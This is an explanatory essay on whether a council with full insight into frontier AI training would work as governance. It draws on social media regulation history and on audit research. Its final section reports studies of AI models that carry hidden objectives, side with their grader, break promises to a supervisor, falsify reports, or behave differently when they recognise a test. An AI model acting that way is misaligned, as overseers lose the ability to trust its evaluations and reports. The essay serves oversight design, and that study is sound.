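# Would a central council with full insight into AI training work as a form of governance?

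## What would such a council be, and what would it inspect?

A central AI training council is a proposed permanent body that would oversee how companies build their most advanced AI systems. Its appointed members would have a standing right to examine a company's training work, and they would use what they learned to judge the company or limit what it does. Proposals differ on almost everything else, including who appoints the members, whether the council is a state regulator or a private board, and whether it can give orders.

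The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. People outside those companies can usually only send text to a finished model and read what comes back. Auditors call this black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found that audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on it. Full insight would add access to the training data, the code, the model's internals, the records that training leaves behind and the staff who did the work.

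### From raw text to a released model

Frontier developers publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, publishes nearly everything about its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of its language models from start to finish. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Training adjusts these weights. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards, but it went through the same broad stages of training as the commercial models.

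Developers start by collecting text. The Olmo team assembled a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), much of it from web pages and academic PDFs. From this they mixed roughly 6 trillion tokens for training, repeating some of the documents they rated more highly. They made many of these choices by training small trial models and comparing their scores, so anyone who wants to know why a source was included needs the trial results as well as the mixture. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes similar steps in its 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its staff combined pages from the company's own web crawler with public and private datasets and text written by other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the result, but the exact mix is a trade secret.

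In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from this collection. Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 45 days, at first on 512 specialised chips and then on 1,024. The team saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment in training, and kept logs of the run. The human decisions here are mostly about settings, hardware and when to stop.

Ettinger and colleagues then trained the model in a shorter stage, which they call midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. They ran this stage twice in parallel, merged the resulting models and used test scores to decide which checkpoints to keep. They also deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the data. They therefore began shaping the model's later behaviour before post-training, the stage usually credited with it.

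That stage is fine-tuning, which is later training on smaller, chosen material. The Olmo team trained the model to imitate worked answers, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Commercial developers also apply written policy at this stage. Anthropic fine-tunes its models towards a model constitution, a document that states the values and rules a developer wants a model to follow. It also hires crowd workers, through outside platforms, to choose between answers and to try to make the model misbehave. The company decides what the constitution contains. Frazier (2026) points out in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other leading developers.

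The last stage of Olmo 3's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The records from this stage include the tasks, the scoring rules and transcripts of the attempts. A badly built task can reward unwanted behavior. Anthropic's staff found such tasks when they reviewed the records of a 2026 training run, and they removed them from future runs. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took the Olmo team only about nine days, although they ran each stage several times with different settings, and the versions they did not release are also records.

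Before releasing a model, the developer tests it and decides who may use it, though its own employees may already be using it by then. Anthropic gave an unusually full account of this step for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. The company reviewed the model internally for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February. Specialists later wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and an official titled the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how the model changed the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic then released the model only to a small number of partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said its written safety policy did not require this limit. Outside testers supplied evidence, but Anthropic made the decisions itself.

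### What full insight covers

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) ranks access to a model by level. At the lowest level, an auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the scores from which the answer derives, and the one above that adds the activity inside the model, layer by layer. Complete access to the internals is called white-box access, though usage varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes weights, training procedure and source code but typically not the training data, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the data as well. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents, code, data and the findings of a company's own tests.

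Full insight covers all of these and the people as well. Most of the items below come from Brundage and colleagues' list of what an auditor might ask a company for, rearranged to follow the stages of training.

| Subject | What a council could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Data | The source collections, the final mixtures, the filtering code, and where each dataset came from |
| Pretraining | Training code and settings, checkpoints, logs, and the trial runs behind design choices |
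| Fine-tuning | Example answers, preference pairs, instructions to crowd workers, the model constitution and its drafts |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, transcripts of attempts, and tasks that staff withdrew |
| The model itself | Weights and internal activity, a version without safeguards, and the means to fine-tune a copy |
| Computing | Logs of which training runs used which chips, set against the runs the company declared |
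| Decisions | Internal test results, incident reports, approval emails, board minutes |
| People | Interviews with engineers, executives and board members, and a seat at some meetings |

The table includes computing logs because a company could train a model without telling the council. The other items concern models the council already knows about.

Much of this material exists in a form that a developer can hand over, since the Olmo team published its data, code, checkpoints and logs online. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanied a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage. Board minutes and staff interviews are harder to hand over, and so are the weights of a frontier model, which a thief could run or alter. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the same problem for a company's own auditors. Professional standards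 expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to records, systems and personnel, yet every extra person with access to the weights increases the risk of misuse.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and full insight corresponds roughly to the third. At that level, every company activity is in scope unless someone shows otherwise, and the auditors monitor the company for years. Brundage and colleagues consider this level very difficult to reach today. They place the best current practice at the first level, where a small team works for a few weeks and trusts most of what the company tells it.

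The public gets far less than any auditor. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5 in two sentences on its Transparency Hub, a website about its models and safety practices. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) listed the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. European officials can get somewhat more. On the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, a developer describes its training process in a recommended 400 words and the reasons for its main design choices in a recommended 200. The developer also records where the data came from and how much computing power and energy the training used. The Commission's AI Office sees the answers only if it asks, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. The completed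 form is a summary in the developer's own words, whereas a council with full insight would have the material it was based on.

### Seeing, judging and stopping

Access to a company's AI training does not by itself oblige the company to do anything differently. It helps to distinguish access from the power to publish a judgement and the power to stop or change a training run, because a council can have one without the others. Proposals often treat the three as one.

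An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe would see confidential material and issue a conclusion. The company's board would get the full report and outsiders might get a shortened one, but the auditor could not order the company to do anything. A body can also have power over training while seeing very little of it. For example, a government can require notice of any training run above a set amount of computing, and delay the run, before it knows anything else about the model.

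In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) borrows institutions from nuclear regulation and describes how the power to stop a training run might grow in steps. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, and in time a regulator might have to approve the run before it began. At release, if tests did not show the model to be safe enough, the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards, or fine-tuning on different data.

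The cost of an intervention depends heavily on when the council makes it. If the council refuses permission before training, the developer loses only a plan. If it halts training partway, the developer loses the money already spent on computing. Computing for the whole of Olmo 3 would have cost about $2.75 million at rental prices, and a frontier model costs many times that. By release, the developer has spent all the money, but the council has a finished model to test.

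### Forms a council could take

The mildest version is an advisory panel, which looks at what a company agrees to show it and gives advice that the company may ignore. Belfield's steps lead to a licensing regulator, a state agency whose consent a company would need to start a large training run or release the resulting model. A self-regulatory organisation is a rule-making body that an industry funds and a government agency supervises. Embedded evaluators, which companies tried in 2026, are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. A citizens' panel would consist of ordinary people, perhaps drawn by lot, as in Frazier's plan for a council to choose among model constitutions.

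These forms can be combined. For instance, a regulator could place embedded evaluators in each company and act on their reports. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors overseen by a non-profit body that would write auditing standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What "workable" means

A council is workable if it can get access, understand what it sees, act in time, stay impartial and be held to account. Each of these conditions needs a more precise definition before anyone can test a design against it.

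Access means that the council can obtain the items in the table without the company choosing which ones, and has some way to notice when something is missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of logs, protected channels for employees to report problems, and a rule that an unjustified refusal counts against the company. They also want auditors to check a company's use of computing power against the training runs it has declared, though they admit this is hard to do well.

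A council that had the records would not necessarily understand them. Nobody can read 9 trillion tokens, or tell what a model does by looking at a list of its weights. The council would need staff who can use this material to work out correctly how the model behaves. The staff would also need equipment. Goyal and colleagues treat the number of questions an auditor may put to a model, and the computing power available to analyse the answers, as resources separate from access.

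The council acts in time if its findings arrive before the decisions they bear on are made. Olmo 3 went from the start of training to a tested model in about 56 days. Frontier runs take longer (months, according to Belfield), but fine-tuning can change a model within days. Brundage and colleagues expect even a second-level audit to last several months.

An impartial council would reach the same finding from the same evidence, whichever company it concerned and whoever was paying. The usual fear is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. A council would also not be impartial if it gave in to a government that wanted a particular company helped or punished.

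The council would be accountable only if someone outside it, such as a court, a legislature or the public, could find out what it decided and why, challenge its decisions and replace its members. Much of what it saw would be confidential, so its reports would be redacted before publication. They would still need to contain enough for an outsider to tell whether the council did its job.

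## Why did governments act late on social media, and what follows for AI?

Supporters of AI oversight often point to social media as a precedent. Facebook, YouTube and their rivals gained billions of users before any large government wrote a general law for them, and American juries did not weigh what the companies knew about harm to children until 2026. *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay on the security expert's blog Schneier on Security, draws the usual lesson that the risks of AI look familiar and that this time there is still a chance to act early.

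A council with full insight into AI training would mainly give officials more information, so whether it would help depends on why governments acted late on social media. If officials knew enough and still did nothing, more information would not have changed much.

### From Section 230 to the verdicts of 2026

The US Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, so someone harmed by a post can sue its author but usually not the site. For the next two decades, social media companies wrote and enforced their own rules, and American regulators stepped in mainly when a company broke its promises. In 2011, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with deceiving users about privacy. Facebook settled,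 and a 2012 order required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

The order was already in force when Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook. About 270,000 people took it, but the app also collected data about their friends. Up to 87 million profiles reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *The Guardian* reported the harvesting in December 2015, which is how Facebook's executives learned of it. Little happened until March 2018, when a whistleblower gave a fuller account and the story became a scandal. The FTC opened an investigation that month, and in July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty.

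In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, had copied before she left. On a 2019 slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that most teenagers in the research reported good effects or none.

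Europe legislated first. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022 and has applied it in full since February 2024. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from these platforms. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act that December, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The UK passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and its duties to protect children in July.

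In the United States, courts acted before Congress did. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that in March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty for each, $375 million in total. The violations concerned what Meta, Facebook's parent company, had told young people about the risks of its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended $3 million more in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would.

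In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to accept five years of court-supervised reforms. Later that month, eight days into another trial, Meta agreed to settle with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to a court's approval, while the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) gives $18 billion. New Mexico, which had stayed out of the settlement, won a second case against Meta, this one over Cambridge Analytica. In October the judge set the penalty in that case at $25 billion, and Meta plans to appeal.

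The penalties for Cambridge Analytica have varied enormously. California settled its claim in March 2026 for $50 million, a five-hundredth of the New Mexico figure, according to PPC Land's *California court signs 50m Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls*. A company deciding in 2014 how carefully to vet app developers could not have guessed how large the penalty for carelessness would be. Late penalties, however large, are therefore a poor substitute for early supervision.

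### What the regulators did not know

Governments acted late partly out of ignorance. The New Mexico judgment quotes internal Meta documents that would have alarmed regulators. In June 2019, company staff tested what Instagram recommended to adults who behaved like groomers, and 26% of the accounts it suggested belonged to teenagers. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use. Another, from May 2020, linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time in the app.

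A council with full insight could have read each of these documents the month staff wrote it. It could also have asked for the results of the company's experiments. Platforms routinely test changes on random groups of users, and these tests give much better evidence of cause than surveys do.

It would still have lacked two things. The first was records that the company never made, which a right to see everything would not have recovered. After the 2018 scandal, Facebook promised a comprehensive investigation of app developers who might have misused data. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that the judge found the company knew it could not do this, largely because it had kept poor records and had not vetted the developers when it gave them access.

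The other is knowledge about society that no company's files contain. Meta's documents show what its staff measured and believed. It is harder to establish how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health social media caused. The New Mexico judge also heard evidence about genes, families, poverty and violence, and concluded that problematic use was one cause. Meta maintains that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. An expert council reading the same files in 2019 would probably have disagreed about how much social media was responsible, but it would hardly have needed to settle that before objecting to the recommendations to groomers.

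### Law, will and speed

American regulators also lacked legal power. Section 230 blocked most claims about harmful content, and the First Amendment limited what legislators could replace it with. The FTC could punish deception but had no general authority over platform design. If a council had seen the groomer test in 2019 but could only inspect, it would have had to pass the results to someone with the power to act, and it is not obvious who that was.

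Lawyers eventually got around Section 230 by suing over features such as endless scrolling and autoplay instead of the posts themselves. The New Mexico Department of Justice called the August ruling the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence, but the judge did not regulate Meta's algorithms directly, according to the Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*. Insight into the company helped the case, because the argument about design relied on internal documents about what the features were for. A council could have supplied that evidence years earlier if it had been free to share it.

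Missing facts are a weaker explanation for the lack of political will. After the 2021 leak, Haugen testified to the Senate and both parties expressed outrage. In July 2024 the Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House of Representatives. Privacy law had stalled in much the same way. *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, attributes that deadlock to disputes over whether individuals could sue, whether a federal law would override state laws, and whether companies would need consent in advance. None of these disputes was about what happens inside a company. The essay on Schneier's blog also blames the industry's political donations.

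Disclosure did prompt some officials to act, however. State attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Instagram within weeks of the leak, and most of them sued in 2023. A council could have had a similar effect if it had published its findings. If it had reported only in confidence to the company and a regulator, it would not have changed public opinion and probably would not have influenced Congress.

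The remaining cause was the slow pace of legislation and litigation. The British government set out its plans for online safety in April 2019, and the protections for children took effect more than six years later. New Mexico filed its child safety case in December 2023 and obtained a final judgment in August 2026, which is fairly quick for litigation of this size. A council with standing access would have shortened the time investigators spend extracting documents, but not a legislature's debates or a company's appeals.

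In the two best-known cases, most of the delay came after the facts were out. Facebook's slide about teenage girls dates from 2019. The public learned of it about two years later, and the first verdicts came four and a half years after that. In the Cambridge Analytica case, a newspaper had the essential facts in December 2015, the scandal broke 27 months later, and New Mexico's penalty came eight and a half years after that. These dates are a very crude measure of how much ignorance mattered, because the leaks were partial and the courts needed far more evidence than the newspapers had. But they count against the idea that ignorance was the main obstacle.

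### An assessor inside Facebook

For several years, outside experts from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy practices under a government order. Their work is a better test than guessing what a council might have done. The assessments involved substantial effort. In a letter that the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2013) obtained through a records request, Facebook described the first one as fifteen weeks of intensive work at its headquarters, with more than 65 in-person meetings.

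In its third assessment, which covered the two years to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. Facebook's executives had known about Cambridge Analytica for 14 of those 24 months. CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* noted that the redacted report did not make clear whether anyone had told PwC. PwC's staff could also have learned of it from *The Guardian*, which had published the story.

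The explanation lies mostly in what the assessors set out to check. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, examined the published versions and found that they were attestations, in which the company's management states what its controls are and the assessor looks for evidence that the statement is true. Management might state that developers must agree to Facebook's data policy before receiving any data. The assessor then confirms that the policy exists and that developers accept it. Nobody has to check whether developers obey it, which was the question that mattered with Kogan's app. Gray quotes a security specialist who compares this to a high-jumper who also designs the bar.

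According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, the assessors' professional rules allowed a company to choose the standard for its own assessment and change it the next time, as Facebook did. Assessors needed only a "reasonable basis" for their conclusions, and in practice a written policy often counted as evidence.

PwC also worked for the company it was judging. Chopra (2019) made this point in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* when he voted against the FTC's settlement that year, and added that such monitors often lack independence from the firms that pay them. PwC could plausibly have softened a finding to keep a client, but the published record does not show that it did, and the attestation method alone is enough to explain the result.

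The FTC also had access but made little use of it. The 2012 order gave it broad rights to Facebook's documents, and it could seek fines for violations. Letters obtained by EPIC show that FTC staff asked in 2015 and again in 2017 whether PwC had properly covered the companies Facebook had bought. They accepted the reassurances they received. EPIC is not a neutral interpreter of the letters, since it had campaigned for the order and was suing the agency for the records, but they still don't look like vigorous enforcement.

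The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes PwC's next report, submitted in June 2019. PwC said it could not complete the assessment, but would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective. It found fault with how Facebook authorised developers and handled misuse of data. The firm, the company and the order were the same as for the previous report. The main visible difference was that the FTC, Congress and the press were all investigating by then, so PwC seems to have looked harder once everyone knew there was something to find. A council would be most useful before problems are widely known.

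FTC (2019) announced a sensible replacement order for Facebook. The assessor must gather and test its own facts and may not rely primarily on what management says, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook may not mislead the assessor and must review the privacy risks of every new product before launch.

Under the new arrangement, the consulting firm Protiviti took over as assessor and soon found problems, identifying "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme in July 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2023). In May 2023 the FTC responded by proposing to tighten the order again. The assessor, which could previously only report, would have gained the power to delay product launches. According to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, by Kelley Drye, a law firm critical of the plan, Meta could not have released any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed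 in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps.

Meta said it had spent vast resources on the programme, accused the FTC's chair of antagonising American business, and disputed the agency's authority. In November 2026, more than five years after Protiviti's report, a lawyer for the company told a federal judge that only the court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Better access had produced a better finding, but Meta and the FTC were still disputing who could act on it.

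The August 2026 settlement provides for another independent auditor, with "expansive access" to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. That right is an improvement on the 2012 order. Whether the auditor does better than PwC will depend on whether its staff test how the platforms behave or mostly read Meta's descriptions of them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook also set up an Oversight Board, which looks much more like a council. It began hearing cases in October 2020, and its members included law professors, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Facebook put $130 million into a trust to pay for the Board and added $150 million in 2022. The trust was meant to stop Facebook from cutting off the Board's money whenever it disliked a decision.

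The Board rules on whether Meta was right to remove a particular post or leave it up. Meta must obey the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

Users submitted more than a million appeals to the Oversight Board by the end of 2021, and the Board decided 20 cases that year, about one for every 50,000 appeals. It picks cases that raise wider questions, much as a supreme court does, which partly explains the low ratio. It overturned Meta's decision in 14 of the 20. By late 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had at least partly carried out, or begun work on, about three quarters of them. One result is that Meta now tells users more specifically which rule they have broken.

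These figures show that the Board's funder did not control it. The Board was weak because of limits on what it could see and what it was allowed to judge. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. One of the questions it refused to answer was how the news feed, which ranks posts for each user, had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The Board had no right to examine the ranking system for itself.

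The Board also learned the scale of one important programme, cross-check, from the press. Cross-check gave many prominent users an extra layer of review before Facebook removed their posts. Facebook had told the Board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021 that it covered millions of users. The Board publicly complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. It later reviewed the programme and found that cross-check served the company's business interests more than the company's stated commitment to human rights.

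Meta could also bypass the Board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the Board first. Three months later, the Board criticised the changes as hasty.

The Board judges posts, so it never had authority over notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling, the design features at the centre of the 2026 trials. An AI company could set up an equally distinguished council to hear complaints about individual chatbot answers. That council might correct many bad answers without ever seeing the scoring rules used to train the model to produce them.

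### Acting early means acting on guesses

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

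When Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006, a regulator could have demanded a different design at almost no cost, but it would have had no good reason to. A council with complete access to the company that year would have found no research on the feed's effect on teenage depression, because nobody had done any. By 2019 the research existed, but the feed supported an advertising business worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Full insight might therefore have brought action forward from 2026 to around 2020, but probably not much earlier.

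Collingridge advised regulators to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to watch closely for signs of error, rather than try harder to predict. A council that only inspects suits this advice rather well because it can examine a company's records without committing to a theory of what will go wrong, whereas one that approves or forbids training runs has to act on such a theory from its first day.

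In its essay, ITIF argues against rushing to regulate. It says early rules for social media would have helped only if lawmakers had known what a better internet looked like, and people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less. ITIF also warns that rules can do unintended harm, citing an American law against online sex trafficking that may have put sex workers in danger. It expects premature AI rules to cost the economy a great deal and to help China.

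The argument is strong where people disagree about goals, as they do over political speech. It is much weaker for the 2019 groomer test, because nobody defends recommending children to predators. ITIF also wants governments to start by identifying specific harms, which they can hardly do without evidence from inside the companies. Its objection is therefore stronger against early prohibitions than against early access.

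Early rules can also entrench the largest firms, which can best afford to comply. The EU's data protection law of 2018 provides some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Small suppliers lost the most, so market concentration rose by 17%. Overall, these effects had faded by the end of the year, but they persisted among advertising suppliers.

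A council limited to frontier models would spare most small companies, but it could put the next company to reach the frontier at a disadvantage. That company would have to meet expectations the council had formed by watching its established rivals, and pay for the staff and record-keeping those rivals already had.

### Where AI differs

The essay on Schneier's blog lists five traits that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, viral spread, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service) and monopoly. These traits mostly concern how companies sell a product, so a council that inspected training would find only limited evidence of some of them. It could discover that a developer rewarded a model for prolonging conversations or favouring an advertiser's goods, but it would learn little from training records about how hard the company made it for customers to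 leave.

The legal position is different too. Section 230 protects a site from liability for what other people write, whereas a chatbot generates its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not cover chatbot output. If courts agree, AI companies will face lawsuits much earlier in their history than Facebook did. An expert in the New Mexico social media case has already testified about sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots. Governments have also been quicker to pass laws on AI, including the EU's AI Act.

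A council can examine a finished AI model before release. This is harder with a social media platform, because its harms emerge from what millions of users do with it and its engineers adjust it continually. Some mistakes with AI may be impossible to correct, though. A court can order Instagram to switch off notifications at night, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once copies have spread, so penalties ten years later would do little to limit the harm.

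The most important difference is that AI developers often do not know what their models have learned or how the models will behave in a new situation. Facebook's researchers had already measured many of the harms, and outsiders mainly needed to see their slides. A council could obtain every record an AI developer holds, still not find the answer, and have to do the research itself.

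## What would full insight into training reveal, and what would it miss?

If a council has to do its own research on what models have learned, the best argument for full insight is that it allows experiments outsiders can't run. With the weights, the training data and a few checkpoints, an inspector could trace a strange answer back to the data, measure activity inside the model as it responds, or train a copy further to see how its behaviour changes.

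In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model and asked teams to find it. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. The result fits the argument Casper and colleagues made a year earlier that black-box audits are inadequate.

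The experiment by Marks and colleagues is weaker evidence of how well a council would do. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Marks and colleagues also knew what they had hidden, so they could tell whether a team had succeeded. A council would have no such answer key, so if its inspectors found nothing, it would not know whether they had missed something.

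### Small datasets with wide effects

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that it would be a mistake for an overstretched council to neglect fine-tuning data, even though it makes up a tiny share of the text a model trains on. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for an effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on risky financial advice or on recommendations about extreme sports. Such a model may then give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a more familiar side effect, in which fine-tuning only makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

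An inspector who read the financial examples would see that the advice was bad, but could not tell from them that the model would get worse at answering, say, medical questions. To find that out, the council would need to test the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning on a wide range of subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes a benchmark that works this way, measuring how far fine-tuning shifts eight kinds of bad behaviour. It compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, so that researchers don't blame the bad examples for changes that any fine-tuning would cause.

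Access to a model's internals might give some warning of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is a long way from a practical early-warning system, but nobody could build one without such access.

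Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce the effect, but it was sensitive to trivial features of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on how long the example answers were. Scores also shift substantially when a different judge marks the same answers.

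This unreliability makes a council's job harder. Staff could learn to recognise and object to a kind of data that always caused misalignment, but if the result depends on the model and the length of the answers, they can't approve a dataset just by reading it and have to test the trained model. The failed replications are not very reassuring about frontier models either, because Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mostly in the largest models they tried.

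### Models that side with their grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning could learn to do whatever it expects its grader, the program or model that scores its attempts, to reward, instead of what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to see even in the finished model's behaviour, because a reward-seeking model acts identically to a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards the right things.

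Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a way to test whether a model sides with its grader. They make two copies of the model and fine-tune each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents describe a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each writes in the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is siding with the grader, and the gap between the copies measures how strongly. The researchers used documents instead of telling the model what the grader wanted because a capable model might take such a statement as a test.

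They first tried the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users and the company's leaders, respectively. It usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The researchers then studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the increase was small or uncertain on some sets.

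The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

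An ordinary honesty test could easily have missed this. The late checkpoint looked fairly trustworthy when its training had taught it that the grader valued honesty, and a company's safety tests might give a similar impression. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe any model that OpenAI released, but they show why a council would want checkpoints as well as the final model. By comparing them, the council could find out roughly when a bad tendency appeared and raise it with the company in time to change the training.

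Reading transcripts of the model's attempts would be a poor substitute. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so some of those actions came without any open reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

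The experiments on coding style alone required 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 checkpoint, or 144 in all. A council with the right to inspect checkpoints could not repeat this work unless it also had the computing power and software to fine-tune them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

If a council tested only the finished model to avoid all this, the results may be less reliable than tests of a car or a drug, because language models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often state that they are in an evaluation, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

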